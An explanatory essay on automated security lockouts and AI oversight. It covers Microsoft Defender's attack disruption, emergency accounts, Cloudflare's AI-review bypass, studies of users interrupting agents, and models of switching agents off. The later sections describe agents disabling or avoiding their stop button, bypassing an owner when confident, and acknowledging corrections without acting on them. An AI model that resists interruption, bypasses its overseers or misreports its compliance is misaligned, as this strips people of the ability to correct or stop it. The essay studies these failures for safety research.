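Speed is the main argument for acting without approval. Microsoft describes an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, where a user had opened a malicious file. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender selected the computer for isolation at 09:25:02 and finished isolating it at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alert. Waiting 20 minutes for approval would have given the attacker more than nine times as long. Microsoft chose this case to promote the feature, so it shows how fast the defence can be but not how often it is right.

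### What it does without asking

The actions differ in how much access they take away from the user. In the table, Active Directory is the list of accounts on a company's own servers, and Entra ID is its counterpart in Microsoft's cloud.

| Action | What stops working | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Disable user | signing in with the account, in Active Directory, Entra ID or both | security staff re-enable the account |
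| Contain user | the account's access to other protected computers, such as shared files and remote desktop sessions | security staff release the user |
| Isolate device (preview) | most network traffic, except to security services | a time limit expires, or security staff release the device sooner |
| Contain device | communication between the device and protected computers | security staff release the device |

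The "Semi" automation level is less cautious than it sounds, because Microsoft explains that a group of devices on this level still gets attack disruption without manual approval. To prevent that, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises for only a few devices.

According to Microsoft's overview, security staff see a tag on the incident, a yellow banner, and a diagram that marks the disabled accounts and contained devices. The overview mentions no message to the person affected. She would notice only the effects, such as a password that no longer works, or a shared folder that won't open although her email still does. She could easily mistake this for a network fault and waste time restarting her laptop.

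Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* says security staff can reverse an action by opening the incident in the Defender portal, clicking the account or device in the diagram, and choosing "enable user" or "release from containment". The same choices are available in the portal's Action center, which lists past actions. Microsoft expects staff to finish investigating first.

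Prinos and Brush found that they could automate the release of isolated devices but had to release contained users by hand in the portal. If Defender wrongly contained 200 people and each release took a minute, the last person would wait more than three hours. A script that re-enables accounts would not release these users, because containment does not disable their accounts. Some companies run such a script regularly to keep every current employee's account enabled, and Microsoft warns that the script could restore accounts that Defender has disabled during an attack.

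### How often it is wrong

Microsoft says its containment actions maintain a confidence level of 99% or higher, based on real use. It defines confidence as precision, the share of detections that were real attacks. At 99%, one detection in a hundred is a mistake. This appears to be the only published accuracy figure, and Microsoft judges the detections itself, using machine learning and expert review. It does not say how many people it has locked out by mistake.

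Average precision can also be much higher than the precision for some users. Suppose Defender acts against 950 accounts belonging to ordinary staff and 50 belonging to administrators, and five actions in each group are mistakes. Precision is 99% overall, but 99.5% for ordinary staff and 90% for administrators. Such a gap is plausible because administrators, like attackers, routinely change passwords and run commands on many machines.

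Prinos and Brush ran an outside test of Defender, though they work for the security company Horizon3.ai and used its attack tool. They attacked an eight-machine laboratory network that Defender was protecting. In two tests run two days apart with the same settings, user containment blocked 111 actions and then 991. The researchers later began clearing old alerts and risk scores between runs, and the next two starting counts were 2 and 71. One later test still produced more than 900 blocked actions, so the cleanup did not make the defence predictable.

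In the researchers' early trials, alerts left over from earlier attacks led Defender to contain accounts and isolate machines before the next attack could progress. An employee whose laptop raised alerts last week may therefore be more likely to be locked out this week, whatever she does. The researchers could not see why Defender made any particular decision. No ordinary employees worked on the network, so the test did not measure how often Defender locks out users by mistake.

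A defence's past precision is also a poor guide if attackers start provoking mistakes on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an attack that creates convincing signs of a break-in so that the defence disables the organisation's own access. The paper calls for safeguards based on an account's privileges. One might be a rule against disabling the last working administrator account.

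### The owner and the intruder

Suppose an intruder has stolen an administrator's password and controls her laptop. Whatever the defence observes, it can update its suspicion by this rule:

odds of an intruder afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | intruder) / P(evidence | owner)

P(evidence | intruder) is the probability of seeing the evidence if an intruder is at work, and P(evidence | owner) is the probability if the owner is. Both can enter the correct password, so the ratio of these probabilities is 1 and the odds of an intruder stay the same. Behaviour is stronger evidence, but an owner dealing with an emergency may also work at odd hours and run unusual commands.

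The same reasoning applies to an appeal, because if a locked-out user could click "This was me" and enter her password, the intruder could too. A safe override has to depend on something an intruder is unlikely to have, or restore so little access that it hardly matters who receives it.

### Emergency accounts

To guard against lockouts, Microsoft advises every organisation that uses Entra ID to keep at least two emergency, or "break-glass", accounts with the Global Administrator role, which carries very wide powers. The role should be permanently active so that nobody has to approve it during an emergency. The accounts should exist only in the cloud, since an account that depends on the organisation's own servers could fail with them. Preferably, they should not belong to any one employee.

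Organisations often restrict sign-in through automated rules called Conditional Access, for example by requiring a company-managed device. Microsoft recommends exempting the emergency accounts from every such rule that could block them. The accounts still need strong authentication, preferably a passkey on a physical security key, and it should differ from the method administrators normally use. A password in a sealed envelope is no longer enough because the main administration portals require a second sign-in check even for these accounts, as a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site confirmed in 2024.

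The keys belong in fireproof safes in separate places, where several authorised people can reach them. Those people should use the accounts only from a designated secure workstation. Every sign-in should alert other administrators, and a review afterwards should establish whether it was a drill, an emergency or misuse.

Microsoft recommends a rehearsal at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Staff sign in, perform an administrative task, check that the alerts arrive and update the list of authorised people. They should also change the safe's combination regularly, and whenever someone who knows it leaves.

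A rehearsal can reveal an unintended deadlock. For example, a company might require approval each time someone activates an administrator role. If it names no approvers, the default approvers are the administrators whose roles are already active. When no administrator role is active, nobody can approve a new activation, and the company can no longer administer its system.

### The only administrator

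Suppose a company of 40 people has one administrator. At nine in the evening, she uses a laptop that raised an alert the week before to run a script that changes settings on every computer. Defender flags her account as compromised, disables it in Active Directory and Entra ID, and isolates the laptop.

Entra ID prevents anyone from deleting the last Global Administrator. But Microsoft notes that this safeguard does not stop the account from being disabled on the customer's own servers, where Defender can act. Microsoft says that Defender acts there by default through the built-in system account of the server that manages Active Directory.

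The administrator knows which button would undo the decision, but she can't sign in to the portal that contains it. If she waits, the laptop's isolation will expire. Microsoft describes no such time limit for a disabled account, so she would regain the laptop but not her administrator rights. She would probably have to persuade Microsoft's support staff that she is the rightful owner, which an intruder could also try to do.

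If the company has prepared an emergency account, she calls the director, who meets her at the office and opens the safe. She plugs the security key into a second computer and signs in, which sends an alert to the director's phone. She reviews the incident, enables her own account, releases the laptop and signs out. The recovery might take an hour, including half an hour's travel. The director can also see who is asking for access, which Defender could not do.

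Emergency access can still fail. The key doesn't work in the isolated laptop because the laptop can't reach the sign-in page. Microsoft says the small-business edition of Defender contains an affected device together with the user accounts on it, so signing in there earlier might have put the emergency account at risk too. A cloud-only account may not be enough if Active Directory needs repair. Microsoft recommends separate emergency access for a company's own servers.

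Exempting an account from Conditional Access also does not exempt it from attack disruption. According to Microsoft, attack disruption has a separate exclusion list, which only a Security Administrator or someone with higher rights can change. The administrator therefore has to add the emergency accounts before anything goes wrong. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* suggests sensitive accounts as candidates for exclusion, while the newer overview generally advises against exclusions. Excluding emergency accounts seems reasonable because nobody uses them for daily work and every sign-in raises an alert.

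Her everyday account is different. Suppose Defender would lock her out by mistake once in five years, and would stop a thief from using her account once in 20 years, saving her 80 hours of repair. Protection then saves an average of 4 hours a year. If she loses 24 hours to each mistaken lockout, she loses an average of 4.8 hours a year and would do better to exclude her account. With the emergency key, she loses only one hour per lockout, or 0.2 hours a year, so protection is clearly worth keeping.

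### Other ways back in

The security key is one of several possible answers to the owner-or-intruder problem, and each asks something different of an intruder.

| Way back in | What an intruder would also need | When it fails the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A second authorised person | that person's help or account | nobody else has the role, or the defence has restricted them too |
| A delay, after which access returns | patience | the work cannot wait |
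| A separate device or key | the key and a working computer | the key is lost or out of reach |
| Limited restoration with a log | nothing, but the access is worth less | the task needs the rights still withheld |

Ending the lockout after a delay is the weakest of these options when used alone. It spares an innocent employee from an endless lockout when no one is available to help, but an intruder can wait too. It works best if someone investigates in the meantime and can extend the lockout.

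For most companies, the easiest remedy is a second administrator, who can often find out by phone whether a colleague ran a script. However, the same incident may affect both administrators. Microsoft describes a feature, predictive shielding, that tries to predict where an attack will spread and applies restrictions in advance, including against the misuse of powerful administrator accounts. The second administrator could therefore lose some of her rights just when she needs them to help.

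A company can also prepare an emergency credential that belongs to an application instead of a person. Merill's *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account* discusses giving an application full administrator rights for this purpose. His readers cast 817 votes, with no clear consensus. Such a credential might work when every administrator's account has failed, but it is one more powerful secret that a thief could find.

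Limited restoration suits most employees better than a separate key. User containment leaves ordinary business communication working where possible, and device isolation can leave chosen services connected. A company could keep its help-desk chat open, for example, so that a locked-out employee could find out what had happened and ask a colleague to vouch for her. A sole administrator needs full rights to undo the decision, so a separate key is better in that case.

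### How often people use a bypass

A company that logs break-glass use can also count how often people resort to it. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, has published such a count for the AI models that review its engineers' code. The AI review is part of a programme to prevent a repeat of two global outages in late 2025. Cloudflare also revised its wider break-glass procedures as part of that programme.

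When a Cloudflare engineer submits a change, called a merge request, up to seven AI reviewers examine it. Another model removes duplicate and doubtful findings and decides whether to block the change. A single warning doesn't block it, but a critical problem or a risk to live systems does. If a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the change regardless of what the models found. Cloudflare provided this override for urgent fixes and AI provider outages.

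Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare engineers used the bypass 288 times across 48,095 merge requests, or 0.6%, which suggests that it had not become routine. This figure is not the reviewer's error rate, because most of the merge requests may never have been blocked, and Cloudflare doesn't publish how many were. Assuming every bypass followed a block, engineers overrode 48% of blocks if there were 600, or 4.8% if there were 6,000.

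Cloudflare's breakdown by reviewer includes 7,425 critical findings. That total can't be used to work out how many changes were blocked, because one merge request can contain several critical findings and the average request went through 2.7 reviews.

Some of the 288 uses may have had nothing to do with a mistake by the AI. The system checks for the comment before a review starts, so an engineer with an urgent fix can skip a review that would have approved it. The count would also miss many mistakes. An engineer can reply "I disagree", and the model may withdraw its finding, or she may rewrite sound code because that is quicker than arguing. Dangerous changes that the models approve would not be counted either, because they don't need the bypass.

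Cloudflare could estimate the AI's errors by asking engineers to judge a random sample of blocked and approved changes without seeing its verdicts. It could also record the reason for each bypass, which would separate urgent fixes and provider outages from disputes over the code.

Engineers could also override the reviewer less formally, by cancelling it. Cloudflare found that they often did so because a model that was thinking for a long time looked like a frozen job. The company began logging every 30 seconds that the model was still thinking, and the problem almost disappeared.

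## Studies of people interrupting agents

Whether a person stops an agent at the right moment depends on what they can see, how closely they are watching and what they will lose by stopping it. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, cancelled AI reviews because they could not tell whether the model was still working or the job had frozen. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured some of these factors, and one measured what agents do after someone interrupts them.

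### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of figures, drawn from interactive use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can have it approve everything automatically. The Decoder reports that new users did so in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News puts the share above 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next.

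People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more, which makes sense because someone who has approved every action in advance has to catch a bad one while it is running instead of refusing it beforehand. Suppose a beginner who approves each action and an experienced user who approves everything in advance each have 1,000 turns, 100 of which contain a mistake worth stopping. The beginner catches 40 mistakes at the approval prompt and 50 by interrupting, while the experienced user catches 90 by interrupting. Both catch 90 mistakes, but the beginner's interruption rate is 5% and the experienced user's is 9%.

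The real data can't show whether this is what happened, because they don't include the mistakes that nobody stopped. People also interrupt because they have changed their minds, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more attentive from the start.

The averages also mix very short turns with very long ones. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study, so half of all turns end before a user has much time to notice anything. Anthropic's figure for the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Interrupting one of these long turns could prevent far more damage, but the published rates don't separate them from the rest.

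Approving each action also protects users less than it might seem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. At one prompt a minute, that would be 1,200 prompts a week, and few people would read them all. A user who switches to automatic approval may therefore lose less protection than the number of skipped prompts suggests.

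### Watching an agent while doing something else

To measure how many mistakes people catch, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Sidekick*, had a computer-use agent make a known number of mistakes on purpose. Thirty participants, with an average age of about 23, solved two-digit arithmetic problems while the agent copied students' scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet. For each of three columns, the agent filled in 16 scores and then introduced two random errors. Each session lasted eight minutes.

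Participants earned 3 points for a correct score and lost 12 for a wrong one. The researchers chose this penalty after pilot trials in which people overlooked errors when the penalty was smaller and avoided the agent when it was larger. How well people watch an agent therefore seems to depend on how much they stand to lose, and participants in the main study had more reason to check than many office workers do.

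The researchers compared three ways of keeping the user informed. The first was an ordinary chat window, and the second added a small, always-visible window with text summaries of what the agent was doing. The third was their own system, Sidekick, whose small window also shows a thumbnail of the agent's screen and changes colour when the agent runs into a problem. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick pauses it and replays what it did, with a spoken summary.

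| Average per session | Chat only | Chat and text window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the spreadsheet | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Seconds spent watching per switch | 12.8 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score, including arithmetic | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |

Sidekick users left significantly fewer errors than either other group and did no worse at arithmetic. The differences in switching and watching time could be due to chance. Sidekick's lead over plain chat in total score could also be due to chance (p = 0.079), but its lead in the spreadsheet score is statistically significant.

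Assuming each session contained all six planted errors and the agent made no others, people corrected about 58% of them with plain chat and 78% with Sidekick, the best display. With Sidekick, they would have missed more than a fifth of the errors despite a heavy penalty for mistakes.

The text window was no better than chat alone. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine", and another could not read the text while calculating. A status display that looks the same whether or not the agent is working properly can give people false confidence.

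These figures also give a rough idea of t_notice, the time a person takes to notice a mistake. If each switch was one visit to the agent, people using plain chat looked about every 36 seconds and watched for about 13, leaving gaps of about 23 seconds. The photograph agent from the earlier examples would delete 46 files in one gap.

The experiment tested Sidekick as a whole, so it can't show which feature helped. In interviews, 21 participants praised the colours. But the window turns yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so two wrong scores in an otherwise correct column might not trigger it. The replay may have helped as much as the colours. The task was also simple and repetitive, because Chang and colleagues found the agents of the time too unreliable for harder work.

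### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Sidekick's participants had a second task ready, but in ordinary use people often don't know whether to start one. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily and whose waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

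Ten of the 12 interviewees often watched the agent to catch errors. One had noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But watching often felt like wasted time, and most found the agent's displayed reasoning hard to follow. One interviewee without a technical background could not judge what the agent was doing and basically trusted it. Eleven had switched to other work while waiting, and seven had used their phones or social media. Even then, they couldn't fully ignore the agent, since it might finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment.

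The researchers then built Sidecar (unrelated to Sidekick), a side chat next to the agent's own chat. It reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions the agent has made without instructions, such as which formula to use for the number of dishes at a shared meal. The user can ask Sidecar questions and draft her next instruction there. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so she can think aloud without affecting it.

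Sixteen other employees tried Sidecar, half making short videos and half building small web tools. Each completed one task with it and one without. Pu and colleagues logged 119 waits, and the median wait was a little over a minute both with and without Sidecar.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
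| Divided attention, median rating out of 7 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand, median rating out of 7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The lower rows are self-ratings. Participants felt less scattered with Sidecar but found the work more demanding, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One said she kept getting a new suggestion while she was still following up the last one.

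With Sidecar, six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game it was building and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person hadn't understood the agent's work until they saw the finished screen. These reports are encouraging, but the study didn't plant errors or count how many people missed, so it provides evidence about attention, while its evidence about catching mistakes is only anecdotal. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, which might have made errors that Sidecar didn't list harder to notice.

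The sessions lasted about an hour, the tasks were not the participants' own, and five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest. Some might ignore the side chat after a week.

A reliable estimate of the waiting time would help people decide whether to stay. The researchers tried using a language model to predict it from the early part of a run, but the predictions were not accurate enough to use. Agents change their approach and go back over earlier steps, which probably makes the wait harder to predict than the wait for a file download.

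### Agents that pause by themselves

An agent can also stop without waiting for someone to notice a problem. In Sidekick, a second AI model compares the screen before and after every action and checks whether the result fits the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. After more than eight consecutive failures, Sidekick turns the window red, pauses the agent, and leaves the next step to the user.

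This suits an agent that is stuck, for example one that keeps clicking a button that doesn't respond. It suits the photograph case less well, because the agent intends to delete the originals. A checker that compares the result with the agent's subgoal would count each deletion as a success, so the deletions could continue undetected.

In 2025, Yi-Hao Peng and colleagues presented Morae, a web agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. They built it for blind and low-vision people, who may have no easy way to tell which options an agent has passed over. In their field study, a participant asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the other flavours or the better-rated alternatives. Because the agent had followed the instruction, a check for failed actions would not have detected a problem.

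Morae uses an AI model to check the user's request against the page's code and a screenshot for choices the request leaves open. If it finds one, it pauses and prompts the user to choose. In trials on real websites, blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with Morae than with other agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and made selections that better matched their preferences.

The method depends on the model detecting that there is a choice to make. It might well pause if two copies of a photograph differed in quality and the woman hadn't said which to keep. But if it mistook an original for a duplicate, it might not detect any choice to offer her.

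AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* cites Anthropic research showing that Claude Code stops for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. This shows that agents begin many of the pauses themselves, but not whether they ask about the right things, since an agent could ask ten questions about file names and none about a deletion.

Each question an agent asks also takes the user's attention. In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should keep a question quietly available if it can wait, and use a stronger signal if delay would be harmful. When several agents are running, their questions may arrive together, even if each is reasonable on its own. Grouping them reduces interruptions but could delay an urgent one. The argument is plausible, but the paper supports it with a desktop prototype and example tasks, such as playing music and comparing share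 prices, where a late answer does little harm.

The wording of a question matters too. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent might subtly nudge the user towards approval. A person who sees only "Delete 40 duplicates?" has little reason to suspect that some are originals.

### What agents do with a changed instruction

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents change what they are doing after a person interrupts. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, is a set of web tasks in which a new message arrives partway through. They started from 165 existing tasks on copies of a forum, a shop, a map, a code-hosting site and a shop's management pages. For each task, an AI model wrote an altered first request and a later message that restored the original meaning, and the researchers checked both by hand.

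The messages were of three types. In an addition, the user supplies a missing detail, such as "only the letters from last year". In a revision, she corrects a mistake: "I said tax, but I meant insurance." In a retraction, she drops a condition, for example that the letters have to be in date order. (These examples are invented.)

The researchers first ran each task without the message and counted the agent's actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through by default, and let the agent continue. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly, calculated from the paper's outcome counts. Some captions in the paper's appendix swap two of the count labels, but its success curves confirm the reading used here.

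| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no message | 13% | 2% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

The top row shows how often the best model met the user's final wishes without receiving the message. It rarely did so when the first request contained a mistake. It did so more often when that request contained an extra condition, because work that meets a stricter request may also meet the looser one.

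The best model succeeded in just over half of the tasks when it received the message. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption, and allowing up to 30 actions raised the success rate only slightly. When a model failed both with and without an added detail, it usually produced more text in the interrupted run.

One of the map tasks shows how an agent can acknowledge a correction without acting on it. The user asks the agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the directions page, enters a starting point in the city centre and clicks Go. The user then says the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the old route. In the successful run, it replaces the starting point and recalculates the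 routes before answering.

When an agent acknowledges a correction, the user should check that it has acted on it. She should look at the "From" field after reading "Understood, starting from Randyland", because that reply could reasonably convince her that the problem was solved. If an agent agrees to stop moving insurance letters into the tax folder, she should check the next letter it moves.

The scores don't measure how much harm the interruption itself did, because the researchers didn't also give the same models the complete request at the start, and some of these tasks might have failed anyway. In another test, the user made three changes one after another, and the final request was again the original one. Opus completed 42% of those tasks, compared with 52% to 55% after a single change. Spreading corrections over several messages may therefore make an agent's job harder, though Haiku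 and Sonnet showed no clear drop.

Zou and colleagues also found that success usually rose with each extra message. For Opus, it rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three. Every message contained information that the task required, so the rise doesn't mean that interrupting an agent more often improves its work.

None of the benchmark's messages told the agent to stop altogether. They reached the model between two actions, with no queue and no command still running. Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw could have failed earlier, because they were held in a queue or because a command was still running. The benchmark tests only what happens after the model receives a message, and even then the best model failed almost half the time. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

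### The cost of stopping

According to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a burdensome restart also discourages people from using emergency stops, and some look for unofficial workarounds instead. The paper proposes a third option, a brief intervention during which the system stays active in the background. The system resumes its normal behaviour after a set time or when the person chooses.

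The reasoning can be put as a rule. A person gains on average by interrupting if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that something is wrong, L is the time she would save by catching it now, and c is the cost of interrupting. Suppose catching the mistake would save 30 minutes of repair. If an interruption forces a ten-minute restart, she should wait until she is more than 33% sure that something is wrong. If a pause costs 15 seconds, it is worthwhile at anything above about 0.8%. With a cheap pause she can act on a vague suspicion.

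The paper's example is the automatic brake on trucks, which may brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch it off in this situation and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the brake for a short, fixed time would remove the need to remember.

The brake should resume automatically because it protects people. A vetting layer should generally do the same, but an acting layer, such as the photograph agent, should stay off until its user restarts it.

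The paper also ranks interventions by the mental effort they require. Pausing takes the least, followed by taking over the task for a while and then by temporarily changing a rule or threshold. More demanding interventions include trying out a change, changing how the system will handle future cases, and managing effects across several processes at once. If people keep making the same intervention, the paper recommends changing the system permanently. For example, someone who always moves letters from one insurer by hand should give the agent a rule about them.

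The paper doesn't test any of these claims. It supports the point about truck drivers with an earlier report on emergency brakes, but offers no data for the general claim that burdensome restarts deter people from interrupting. It derives the ranking of mental effort from a theory of how people plan their actions. It acknowledges that no complete version of the proposed interface exists to test, and that the emergencies the interface is meant for are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

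The other studies are relevant but don't show whether people let more errors through when stopping an agent means starting over. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, but that could be because they use automatic approval more. Sidekick's chat window had a pause button that kept the agent's progress and a reset button that discarded it, but the experiment only compared displays. A direct test would give two groups the same faulty agent, with a pause button for one group and a stop button that forces a ten-minute restart for the other, and count how many errors each group let through before pressing its button.

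## Mathematical models of an agent that can be switched off

Even if a person notices a mistake in time and presses the right key, the stop can fail if the agent has interfered with it. For example, an agent with administrator rights could disable the emergency keys on Linux. An agent that writes its own status messages also affects whether its owner sees any reason to press them. Researchers have built mathematical models to find out when an agent would interfere and how to design one that would not. The agents in these models choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Saying that an agent "prefers" one option means only that the option scores higher than another, not that the agent has feelings about being switched off.

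### What a learning agent picks up from interruptions

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked what such an agent learns when people keep interrupting it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the owner shuts the robot down and brings it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside, although the owner only meant to keep it dry. If the robot could disable its stop button, it might learn to do that instead, because carrying would then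 earn 1 in any weather. Similarly, an agent rewarded for each duplicate photograph it deleted could learn to avoid the folders where its owner tends to step in.

Orseau and Armstrong's answer is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. During an interruption, the agent follows a different policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff:

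probability of an action = θ × I × π_INT + (1 − θ × I) × π

Here π is the probability of the action under the agent's ordinary policy, and π_INT is its probability under the interruption policy. I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, for example because the operator has sent the signal. θ is a cap that starts below 1 and rises towards it. The robot now has experience of standing still in the rain and earning nothing, but no experience of carrying a box and earning nothing.

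"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls a policy safely interruptible if it still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the agent does during them. This must hold for some schedule on which θ, the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect, rises to 1. The agent eventually behaves as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it gains nothing by avoiding the button.

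Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning estimates an action's value from its reward plus the value of the best action available next. Sarsa uses the reward plus the value of the action the agent actually takes next:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action taken

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot does one job a day and γ is 0.9. Sorting earns 0.6. Going outside earns nothing, but once the robot is outside, carrying a box earns 1 and standing still earns 0. On rainy days the interruption forces the robot to stand still.

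| Method | Next value it uses, on average | Value of going outside | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.9 | go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.5 | 0.45 | stay inside |
| Modified Sarsa | 1 | 0.9 | go outside |

Q-learning is safely interruptible because its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, even when the agent is forced to take a different one. Sarsa is not, because it learns the value of the actions the agent actually takes, including forced ones. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa's update, which during an interruption uses an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy instead of the forced one.

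θ is the probability that the agent obeys when someone presses the button. It starts below 1 because the proofs require the agent to keep exploring, which constant interruptions could prevent. As a result, the agent ignores some presses. Under one schedule that works for Q-learning, it ignores a share c / log t of presses after t steps, where the designer chooses c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.1, it would ignore about 0.7% of presses after a million steps. For an agent that deletes files, a button that always works seems worth some loss in learning.

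Much of the problem disappears if the agent finishes learning before anyone uses it, because interruptions on the owner's desktop then don't change its policy. The problem could return if the maker trains a later version on records of real sessions and rewards the ones nobody stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether the repair extends to every learning method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, includes one where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted on a certain square and can step on a button to disable the interruption. An agent that only maximises reward uses the button. The paper lists policy-gradient methods, which developers also use to train language models, and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes works. Scheduled interruptions need a different solution. A robot that stops at 2 a.m. every night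 should not act as if the interruption will never come, because its owner wants it to put down what it is carrying first.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning the wrong lesson from past interruptions, but an agent that plans ahead could still work out that being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a human and a robot.

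The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The robot is trying to benefit the human, but it does not know U exactly. It has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0)

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. If the robot doesn't ask, it has to choose between acting and switching off on its own estimate, and the better of these is worth max(E[U], 0). The advantage of deferring is the difference:

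Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. If the robot is certain, Δ is zero and the human's answer adds nothing.

Suppose deleting a batch of photographs is worth +10 to the owner if they are all duplicates, which has a probability of 0.8, and −20 if some are originals, which has a probability of 0.2.

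- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Asking is the agent's best option, even though it already believes the deletion is probably right. This result depends on the owner's answer carrying information about U. If lightning switched the agent off 20% of the time regardless of what it was doing, leaving itself exposed would be worth only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The agent would then have a reason to protect itself from lightning, but it would still have no reason to stop the owner from switching it off.

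Real owners make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. Above that, an agent that wants only her benefit does better by not asking her. The margin shrinks as the agent becomes more confident:

| Probability that all are duplicates | Value of acting | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
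|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |

An agent that is 99% sure its action is right would bypass an owner who is right 97 times out of 100. If the agent's confidence is justified, bypassing the owner benefits her on average. If it is overconfident, it stops asking when it most needs correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers against overconfident agents, which are hard to correct, and underconfident ones, which are of little use. They don't regard every bypass as a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

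A fixed error rate e is also too pessimistic for someone who takes more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which the probability of allowing the action is 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 10, the owner would refuse a good deletion 27% of the time but allow a bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring would be worth about 5.4, so the agent would still ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines several such models of imperfect people and finds that in all of them, the agent has a reason to leave the person the switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

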